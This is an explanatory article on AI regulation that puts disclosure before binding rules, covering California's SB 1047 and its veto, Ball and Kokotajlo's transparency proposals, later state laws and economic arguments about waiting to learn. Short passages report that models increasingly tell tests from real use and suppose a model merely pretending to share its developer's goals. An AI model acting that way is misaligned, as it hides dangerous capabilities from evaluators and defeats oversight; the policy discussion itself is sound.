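# Transparency as evidence-gathering before binding AI regulation

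## Background: the dispute over when to regulate frontier AI

Transparency as evidence-gathering is an approach to AI regulation in which a government first requires the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to disclose what those systems can do and how the companies manage the risks. It passes binding safety rules only after it has that information. Supporters say this addresses a familiar problem in technology policy. Governments that regulate early know little about what they are regulating, but if they wait, the harm may already be done or the industry may be too settled to change. The approach gained support in the United States after September 2024, when the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have directly imposed safety duties on AI developers.

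### What developers know and governments do not

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A general-purpose model can write prose, program computers, interpret images and do many other jobs, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Lawmakers need a threshold that a court can apply, and they usually base it on the amount of computation used in training, often combined with the training cost or the company's revenue. A threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations recurs in American laws and bills.

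The developer of a frontier model picks the training data, runs the first tests and is the first to use the finished model. Outsiders mostly start learning about the model when it goes on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a public release generates information whether or not the company wants it to, because users report problems, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it. A model that only the developer's own staff use produces none of this information, and regulators have no independent way to find out that it exists or what it can do. Regulators have more access in other dangerous industries. Federal inspectors work inside American nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

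Developers use their models for serious work during this private period. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's Mythos, which staff used widely in the later stages of its development. Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. Outsiders learned about both the internal use and the productivity estimate from Anthropic.

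Developers' own knowledge has gaps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected in the developer's tests. A government that obtained every test result would still have imperfect evidence, though far more than it can gather from outside the company.

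### Disclosure and substantive rules

A disclosure duty can be a transparency requirement, which makes a developer publish information, or a reporting requirement, which makes it inform a government body, often in confidence. A substantive rule instead sets out what the developer must or must not do about a risk.

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, included both disclosure duties and a substantive rule. The disclosure duties would have required a developer to publish its safety protocol, minus trade secrets and passages that might endanger the public, and to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would also have imposed a substantive rule forbidding a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

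A careless company can satisfy a pure disclosure duty by honestly describing its weak precautions, but a substantive rule requires it to improve them or keep the model off the market.

### The timing problem

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, gave the timing problem its standard form, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," because nobody can predict the technology's social consequences. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology has often become so much a part of the economy and ordinary life that controlling it is slow, expensive and extremely difficult.

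In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the pacing problem as the condition "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His earlier chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* attributed the problem to accelerating technology combined with deadlocked legislatures, increasingly rigid agency rules and slow courts. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none.

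Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, treat the pacing problem as worsening the Collingridge dilemma, but the two call for different remedies. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because it would not know what to put in the law. Disclosure helps legislators learn what the law should contain, but does not by itself help them pass it faster.

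Bengio and colleagues call the same problem in AI the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly, and evidence about their risks lags behind. A government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Whether regulating too late is worse than regulating too early is disputed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, a 2025 paper, argues for acting on incomplete information. It reasons that in complex systems the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of stepping in early, such as extra guardrails after a worrying interim test, often only adds up. Delay can then do orders of magnitude more harm. This argument is based on the general behaviour of complex systems, not on measurements of AI regulation, and it assumes that a mistaken early rule will continue to do little harm. Carvão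 and colleagues' point that detailed mandates can lock early assumptions into law is a reason to doubt this.

Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of early technology regulation, raised a different objection in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). He argued that people who invoke the Collingridge dilemma usually propose controlling a technology while it is young, on the precautionary principle that developers must prove a product harmless before selling it. He complained that they seldom offer a detailed plan for doing so, and he expected societies to adapt and "muddle through" as they had before.

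The complaint has some force against general calls to regulate "early and often", but less against Collingridge, who thought the dilemma could be overcome. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), he favoured active governance that adapts to new evidence. A duty to disclose fits that approach fairly well, because a government can impose it early without first deciding which safety measures work.

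### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, call it the first bill at state or national level to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

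If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could have asked a court for damages or an injunction as well.

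Phillips-Robins and Singer report that critics worried the bill's liability provisions would create large legal risks, its shutdown requirement would hurt developers who release their models openly, and its requirement that cloud companies check on customers training large models amounted to surveillance. Critics also feared that the fixed computing threshold would become outdated. This concern applies only partly to the final text, under which a state agency would have reset the computing threshold every year from 2027 while the $100 million floor stayed in place, adjusted for inflation.

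By then the sponsors had already made concessions. In August 2024, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsoring groups, described the amendments on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in an episode titled *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm, developers would have to take "reasonable care", the standard that ordinary law already applies to companies. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges over statements to the government. SB 1047 still banned unreasonably risky releases, so the host, Nathan Labenz, overstated the change when he agreed with another commentator that it had become primarily a transparency bill. But his view shows how much of the bill's remaining support rested on the requirement that companies publish their plans.

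Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He argued that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. For evidence, he pointed to work at the federal AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by state agencies. He also announced that he had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The message did not propose requiring developers to hand over their own test results, which contain much of the relevant evidence.

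Both sides expected work on AI safety policy to continue after the veto. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked the governor but called regulatory efforts to promote AI safety critical and expected work on new standards the following year.

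Disclosure requirements were the obvious smaller step. In October 2024 Dean Ball, who had argued against SB 1047, published a joint proposal for them with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster far more worried about catastrophe. In 2025 state legislators also turned from liability towards transparency, a shift that Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute partly to the fight over SB 1047. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, the disclosure law SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

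### Earlier proposals for watching before ruling

The idea predates the Californian dispute. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they did not measure it. They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they convened experts now and then, which was too slow and haphazard. The data for measuring AI already existed in scores on standard tests, research papers, and estimates of the computing power behind each new system.

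Whittlestone and Clark gave an example of what measurement can achieve without new rules. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that their performance varied with a person's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST, the American standards agency, evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to move from such occasional audits to continuous measurement. They predicted that unwelcome surprises would otherwise lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

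They proposed that governments study only what an ordinary customer could obtain, without seeking privileged access to corporate information. Later proposals dropped this limit. Such study can reveal a lot about facial recognition and other products already on the market, but little about a model that a company uses only in-house.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers report three kinds of internal information. Details of development, including training runs still under way, would go only to government. Descriptions of safeguards and evidence of risks and harms, including near misses, would go to government, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own.

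An executive order from President Biden already required developers to give the federal government information about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify precisely what the reports must contain.

Neither paper recommended that governments delay binding rules until they had the information. Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to speed up regulation, and Kolt and colleagues thought reporting could work either through voluntary commitments or as part of a regulatory regime. Putting disclosure before binding rules goes further than either paper, and it makes the quality of the rules depend on what happens between disclosure and rulemaking.

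### Four links between disclosure and a rule

The difficulties that these authors foresaw show what has to go right along the way.

1. **A duty to disclose.** Developers have reasons to keep quiet: trade secrets, reputation, lawsuits, and the fear that competitors will say nothing. Kolt and colleagues sketched a voluntary scheme in which companies pay a deposit and recover it through good-faith participation, but a company can decline to join a voluntary scheme.
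2. **True and relevant information.** A developer may misreport by accident or on purpose. A duty to disclose test results can also backfire, since a company that must reveal what it finds has a motive to test less. Kolt and colleagues suggested penalties for misreporting, and legal protection for companies that report.
3. **A public body that understands it.** The recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Kolt and colleagues called this combination a new "muscle" that governments would have to grow.
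4. **A legislature or agency that acts.** Whittlestone and Clark warned of a measurement body with poor connections to the rest of government, whose findings never reach a specific decision.

The process stops if any one step fails. An expert agency can do little with a misleading report, and even if it receives and understands an accurate one, there is no binding rule until someone with the authority to make one does so.

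## The 2024 proposal by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo

Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a supporter, published a joint plan for making AI developers disclose more sixteen days after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The plan appeared in a short opinion article in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill but had found in private conversation that they broadly agreed about the state of AI.

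Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. He began writing against SB 1047 almost as soon as its text came out, in a piece titled "California's effort to strangle AI". Later amendments brought the bill closer to his views, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 he described himself as having been moderately opposed by the end. He thought the liability provisions were premature, and he disliked using training computation to decide which models the law should cover. He also feared that groups whose jobs AI threatened, such as teachers' unions and actors, would capture any frontier safety regulator and use it to protect their members.

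Kokotajlo, who supported SB 1047, had worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and policy. He and Ball gave a joint podcast interview in late 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. In it, he said he had left OpenAI that April because he had lost hope that the company would responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. OpenAI's exit papers included a secret promise not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and after a public outcry OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the shares.

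### An argument that both sides could accept

Ball and Kokotajlo begin with how little anyone knows about where AI is heading. Forecasts for the next decade ranged from AI mattering about as much as word processing to the arrival of AGI. Some of the missing knowledge exists inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which do a growing share of the leading research and now publish little of it. These companies had all said that society should set AI policy democratically. Ball and Kokotajlo replied that deliberation is impossible when the public and even many experts "have no idea what is being built".

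Ball and Kokotajlo expected ignorance to lead the public either to pass laws that do more harm than good or to do nothing about a real danger. Ball worried more about the first mistake and Kokotajlo more about the second. They could sign the same article because better information makes both mistakes less likely.

They also feared that a company could build a system of world-changing power in near secrecy, with only its own staff and a few senior officials aware of it. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball said he had started writing about AI because he worried that only a handful of institutions would have superhuman systems. Kokotajlo said that whoever ran the largest computing cluster might command its AIs more completely than any dictator had commanded an army. Confidential reports to the government would do little to address this second fear, since senior officials are among the people who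 might hold too much power. That helps explain why three of the four measures are meant to inform the public.

Ball and Kokotajlo described transparency as "lower-downside" than other kinds of regulation and more likely to win wide support. They were right about support, as SB 53 became law a year later with far less controversy than SB 1047. Their claim about downsides is less well supported. The article does not discuss what might happen while the public is still learning, a risk that a supporter of SB 1047 would want to know about.

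### Notice of a new capability

Under the first measure, a developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in one of its models. The developer's own safety plan would define what counts as major. On the podcast, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which assigns its models to numbered safety levels. If Anthropic became convinced that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3, it would have to announce the change, but it would not have to reveal how it had produced the capability. The notice could go through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could withhold the company's name.

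Such a notice would help a legislator judge whether a danger had arrived or was still hypothetical, and it could come months before the model went on sale. It would help much less with deciding what to do. A committee that receives an anonymous notice would not know whom to call as a witness or whose precautions to examine. Because each company writes its own safety plan, one may report a capability that a rival with a higher threshold does not. The duty to report begins only when the developer "first observes" the capability, so a developer that tests late can report late. The article also sets no deadline in days or weeks.

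### Training goals and model specifications

A model specification is a document in which a developer describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI had already published one, which ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of a business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic had published a similar document, which it calls a constitution, and the standing instructions it gives its chatbot Claude. The second measure would make publication a general expectation, through regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards.

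On the podcast, Kokotajlo illustrated the need for transparency with Google's Gemini, which had put racially diverse people into pictures even when users did not want them. He blamed hidden instructions from the company. The incident was mostly comic, but he found the idea of the same secrecy in a far more capable system terrifying, because only a few people at the company would know what agenda the system was following.

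A published specification would help a legislator tell a design decision from a malfunction. If a chatbot nudges voters towards one party and its specification requires neutrality, the problem is unreliable training, and a rule about testing might help. If the specification permits the nudging, the legislator has to decide whether the law should allow that goal.

The measure does not require developers to report how often their models follow the specification. Ball told 80,000 Hours a year later that he wanted this information too. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, host Nathan Labenz pointed out that a company could get round the measure by dropping its written principles and training its model to maximise users' ratings, which would leave it with almost nothing to publish. Ball doubted that a publication rule would push a company that far, because a model's behaviour is so central to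 the product.

### Safety cases that nobody has to approve

The third measure, the most demanding, would require companies to publish safety cases, in which they explain how a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least why they think it will not cause a catastrophe. The requirement would also cover models still in internal use. Companies could redact sensitive intellectual property from the public version, and no regulator would approve or reject the document. Publication was meant to let scientists and the public criticise the reasoning.

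Kokotajlo said some people had accused him of "safety washing" because other industries use the term "safety case" for something much stricter, perhaps with a numerical estimate of risk. He defended the looser version, arguing that a single paragraph would have been enough for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, because it was too limited to do what people feared. A more capable model, he said, might only be pretending to share its developer's goals, and the company would need many pages of experiments to show that it was not.

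Kokotajlo expected public pressure to raise the standard. People would voice a worry, the company's press office would ask the researchers for an answer, the researchers would spend a couple of days writing one, and the company would publish it. At OpenAI he had argued about these questions over lunch. Some colleagues took them seriously and others dismissed them, and he wanted academics to be able to join the discussion.

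Safety cases would show legislators what evidence companies rely on and where it is weak, which is close to what they need to know to draft a testing rule. But the process Kokotajlo described works only if outsiders find the weak point and draw enough attention to it. A company could answer a serious criticism inadequately, or ignore it, and release the model anyway. The article also leaves open who decides on redactions. If the company decides, it could remove the one experiment its argument depends on.

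### Whistleblower protection

All three publication duties depend on companies telling the truth. Ball explained on The Cognitive Revolution that in a system without government audits or investigations, employees have to enforce the rules. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, an employee must be free to tell the government and prove it. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed SB 1047's final whistleblower provisions as a starting point, particularly those for employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law.

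Both men wanted these reports to go privately to a government body, and neither wanted to protect people who published company secrets. Kokotajlo favoured an anonymous hotline to officials with technical expertise. His own experience had convinced him that legal protection matters even when a lawsuit is unlikely. Some people had advised him to sign OpenAI's exit papers and criticise the company anyway, arguing that it would not dare to sue, but he wanted to be legally safe.

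Whistleblowers could tell a legislator whether a company's published statements were true. Ball estimated that about 250 people really matter at the leading companies, and he admitted he was betting that enough of them had integrity and were too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo thought it entirely possible that companies would push such people out or exclude them from important decisions. Ball also had the impression that the companies were dividing information among smaller groups, partly for security, which leaves fewer employees who know enough to report anything.

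### What each author expected to follow

According to Time, each of the four measures could be a law or a voluntary commitment. The article names no capability, incident or date that would bring a binding safety rule into force or require anyone to consider one. It does not say what should happen after the public has been informed.

The podcast shows how hard it would have been to agree on a trigger. Ball thought that companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years, because he doubted that anyone could write useful rules for that period. He expected disclosure to improve everyone's incentives. In the longer run he hoped for private institutions that would do for AI what insurance had done for merchant shipping, and he cited METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, as an early example. He feared that government examiners would make sure an AGI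 was polite but neglect the risk of it killing people.

Kokotajlo wanted regulation that moved decisions about frontier AI from the companies to the government and the public. If lawmakers mandated only one thing, he would choose transparency, because it would allow for "more competent weighty regulations or interventions later". He agreed that governments had botched a great deal, but supported a government role because he saw no better option, and said he would be glad to see Ball's alternative.

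Kokotajlo saw the four measures as the first stage of regulation, while Ball hoped they would make much of the later regulation unnecessary. A voluntary version fits Ball's plan much better than Kokotajlo's, because a company that can stop disclosing at any time can withhold the evidence for the next rule.

### Ball's later positions

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan during his five months there. He came to support SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours that o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, had persuaded him in September 2024 that far more capable systems were close.

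Even so, Ball would not go much beyond disclosure. "You can do small things now", he said, but large steps would have to wait until people understood the technology and its economics better. His reason was path dependency, the tendency of early choices to constrain later ones. For example, he did not want the law to commit to one way of achieving continual learning, a model's ability to learn new skills after its release. Developers might give models a much longer working memory, in which case today's methods of oversight would need little change. Or they might build models that rewrite themselves as they go, and a law written for fixed models would then target the wrong thing.

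Ball went further in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He proposed turning the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and having government-licensed private auditors check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. He was reacting to the administration's recent decision to cut off public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and he complained that nobody, including the officials responsible, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He now also described a route from disclosure to substantive rules. After a few years inside the companies, the auditors might agree on best practices, and then either they or a government agency might write the definitive safety standards, though he did not say what would oblige anyone to do so.

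The same month, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball discussed his decision to build a policy team at the company. He had concluded that he could not think clearly about the frontier companies as new centres of power without working inside one. Because he was by then among the best-connected outside analysts in the field, his conclusion fairly strongly supports what he and Kokotajlo had written about the knowledge being inside the companies. His new employer also has a large stake in what the law requires. He said he would remain free to publish his own views, and in the essay he asked readers to treat the proposal as his own rather than OpenAI's.

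### Kokotajlo and "AI 2040"

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's research group, AI Futures Project, published its own plan, *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an outside commentary, describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal.

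The deal depends on what the group calls total research transparency, which Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare in August 2026. New data centres would either answer customers' questions or do research and train new models. The customer-facing centres would stay as private as such centres are today. The research centres would publish logs of their activity, and inspectors from the United States, China and other countries would monitor them. Anyone could then see how a company had trained a model and debate whether the method was safe.

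"AI 2040" goes far beyond the 2024 article, which let companies keep the technical details of their work to themselves. Its plan would share the core algorithms with the world, partly so that companies in other countries could catch up and no single one could dominate. Disclosure in the 2024 article was supposed to inform whatever decision came later, whereas in "AI 2040" the governments have already decided to slow down and need disclosure to make sure that nobody is cheating.

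The scenario includes an "AI Transparency Act of 2027", which resembles the kind of law Ball and Kokotajlo first proposed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that such reforms were good but did not seriously change the situation, because the companies would still be racing one another. He also said he might regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thought serious domestic regulation should come first, since it would be easier to achieve and would make the deal more likely.

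The two men still agree that the public, not only the government, should be able to see what the companies are doing. Ball objected in June 2026 to a federal testing programme with classified details because he thought a small circle of busy officials would make worse decisions than a society that could argue in the open. Kokotajlo distrusts reliance on a regulator for similar reasons, since it would have few staff, might lack expertise, and might be captured by companies. Neither still thinks published documents are enough. Ball would add auditors, and Kokotajlo a binding limit on how fast companies may proceed.

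### The four measures in current law

Of the four measures, whistleblower protection has the clearest counterpart in law. California's SB 53 includes it, and in June 2026 Labenz listed it among the ideas that Ball had favoured and states had since enacted.

The state laws only partly cover safety cases. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from Fathom, a group Ball is affiliated with, reports that laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a safety framework and explain what they do about catastrophic risks. Ball said on the 2024 podcast that a safety plan describes a company's general approach, while a safety case argues that one particular system is consistent with that approach. A developer can therefore publish a framework without making the full argument for any one model.

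The three state laws do not require companies to publish model specifications, and doing so remains largely voluntary. Ball was still asking for more disclosure of these specifications in December 2025.

These laws also do not require a developer to tell the public when a model first reaches a dangerous capability. The federal institute that was to pass on such notices is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that its staff had reportedly spent much of the recent security crisis under a stop-work order, unable even to communicate with other agencies.

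## The case for learning first, and the conditions under which it fails

Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on what companies should disclose but not on what governments should do afterwards. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), published in April by two legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest argument for disclosure now and binding rules later. Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of frontier AI for now and build the ability to regulate it well. They want transparency and reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, outside audits, government testing of models, tighter security at the companies and many more technical experts in government. They argue that these measures would cost taxpayers money but would hardly slow innovation.

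The word "radical" refers to the scale of the effort. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money and political capital on preparing. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being useless, a 5 percent chance of improving how the most important invention in history arrives would repay the cost many times over.

### The four premises

The argument begins with the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. Winter and Bullock define transformative AI as AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The only support they offer for the premise is that engineers at some frontier companies say current models write most of the code for the next ones. In a shorter version for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) extended the timeline to "15 years or so" and asked readers to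 accept only a small chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time.

The premise is easy to accept when put that way, but the plan depends a good deal on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in year nine, a government has time to collect disclosures, hire people who understand them and pass a law, whereas in year two it will barely have finished recruiting. A short timeline makes preparation more urgent but leaves less time to learn.

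Winter and Bullock next assume profound uncertainty about what such systems will do and how society should handle them. They point out that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. Lawmakers have made similar mistakes. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have become outdated almost as quickly. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

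The home-taping law is a warning against early rules, but the pandemic is a warning against waiting, since institutions that underestimate exponential growth tend to respond too late. Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it. Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality* (2025), the notice for an early talk on the idea, called the uncertainty "deep, often unresolvable". Disclosure will not help with the part that is unresolvable, but some of it clearly can be resolved. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model can find thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, but a legislator could not learn from a test result of this kind how well society will cope.

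The next premise is that some government oversight is inevitable. Winter and Bullock compare AI with nuclear weapons, which nobody seriously proposes to leave to the free market, and they expect transformative AI to have comparable military importance. They are probably right, but "some degree" of oversight could mean anything from a carefully drafted safety law to a sudden order like the one that cut off public access to Fable. Winter and Bullock would reply that this is why governments should prepare.

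Their last premise, that governments need years to build the capacity to regulate, has the most direct evidence behind it. Private pay for AI experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and both the American government and the EU struggle to fill important posts. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American equivalent, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British figure far too low. An agency that starts recruiting when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock also warned on a Lawfare podcast that Europe's precautionary approach risks the opposite mistake of producing rules that nobody has the expertise to enforce (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*).

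The four premises together make a good case for preparing, but they do not show that governments should hold back binding rules in the meantime. A government could hire experts, collect reports and impose a modest safety rule in the same year. To justify waiting, Winter and Bullock need a further claim, which they make only in passing, that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". A government that starts with the wrong rule may therefore find it hard to change course. Ball gave the same reason for stopping at "small things".

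Winter and Bullock also do not say when the waiting should end. In the essay, they describe conditional rules, which take effect once a specified event occurs, as one way to keep regulation flexible, but they do not propose a particular event.

### Objections about government power

Libertarian critics might say that a government given a new tool will start finding reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock call this concern legitimate and admit they cannot rule out abuse. They answer that most of their proposals give officials information and skill rather than coercive power, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Bullock adds that companies may benefit too, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, a competent agency can write a narrow rule instead of the sweeping one that an ignorant agency may write.

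The answer works for most items on Winter and Bullock's list, since a reporting duty or a good testing team cannot by itself stop a company from releasing a model. It works less well for their advice that an agency, rather than the legislature, should define "frontier model", because the agency could then widen the law's reach without a vote. They accept this in exchange for flexibility and suggest limiting it through narrow delegation and political oversight.

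But political oversight may not protect expertise. A reader commenting on Bullock's article noted that, since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought this would make it very difficult to build the expert staff that radical optionality requires.

A darker version of the objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock left out of their proposals any expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they believe officials abused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They would also like to bar officials from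 using AI systems that fail tests of refusing illegal orders. They argue that many measures help a government protect its citizens without making it much better at threatening them, and their main example is safety testing.

That is a reasonable line to draw, but a government without strong emergency powers will act more slowly on what it learns. Winter and Bullock concede that the classic catastrophes, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with AI, "require quick and decisive executive action above all else". Confidential reporting would also leave the public uninformed, as Ball and Kokotajlo feared.

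### Option value

Economists have studied the choice between acting now and learning first since the 1970s, mostly in connection with the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A developer who waits this year can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once building starts. If people will know more about the wilderness's worth next year, leaving it alone has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

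Fisher and Hanemann (1985) calculate the value of waiting to learn over two periods in *Quasi-Option Value*. Suppose that development in the second period will bring a gain G with probability p or a loss L with probability 1 − p, and that the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. A planner who expects to learn nothing before then would develop anyway, so waiting is worth pG − (1 − p)L to her. A planner who will know the outcome by then would develop only if it were a gain, so waiting is worth pG. The difference, (1 − p)L, is the quasi-option value, which is the expected loss the second planner avoids by being able to decide against development.

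Waiting can still be the wrong choice, because the benefits of immediate development may exceed the quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible projects are always mistakes. Waiting also has no quasi-option value if no new information will arrive, however irreversible the project is.

A legislature that waits to regulate AI keeps its options open if a safety rule would be hard to repeal. But if the harm is permanent, or the technology cannot be withdrawn once people depend on it, waiting is the irreversible choice, and the legislature preserves its options by passing a rule early.

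Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, imagined a policy that would end a pollutant's emissions at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion, with expected benefits of $2.5 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But in ten years the government would know whether the pollution did great or little harm, and on his figures waiting for that knowledge was better by $87 million than acting at once.

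Pindyck then halved the rate at which the pollutant naturally disappears, so that the damage lasted longer. Acting at once was now better than waiting by $162 million. He also tried the original pollutant with a policy the government could reverse, recovering 90 percent of the cost. Acting at once was again better, by $98 million, because the government would get most of its money back if the pollution turned out to be minor.

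Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility, which make an environmental policy hard to reverse, often have a larger effect on the best policy than irreversible environmental damage does. This partly supports Winter and Bullock's point about sticky rules. It may not carry over to AI, because greenhouse gases build up over decades, while a new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked a few months earlier.

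### Economic models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may prove disastrous. Each sector in their model can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. If the new technology is disastrous, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that the technology is safe. If μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous and λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).

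A sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss shrinks as confidence grows, so the planner lets the least dangerous sectors switch first and the most dangerous last.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this by assuming a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. Learning is then slow, since 20 years without a disaster lower its probability only to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly because they assume that it also does more damage when it goes wrong.

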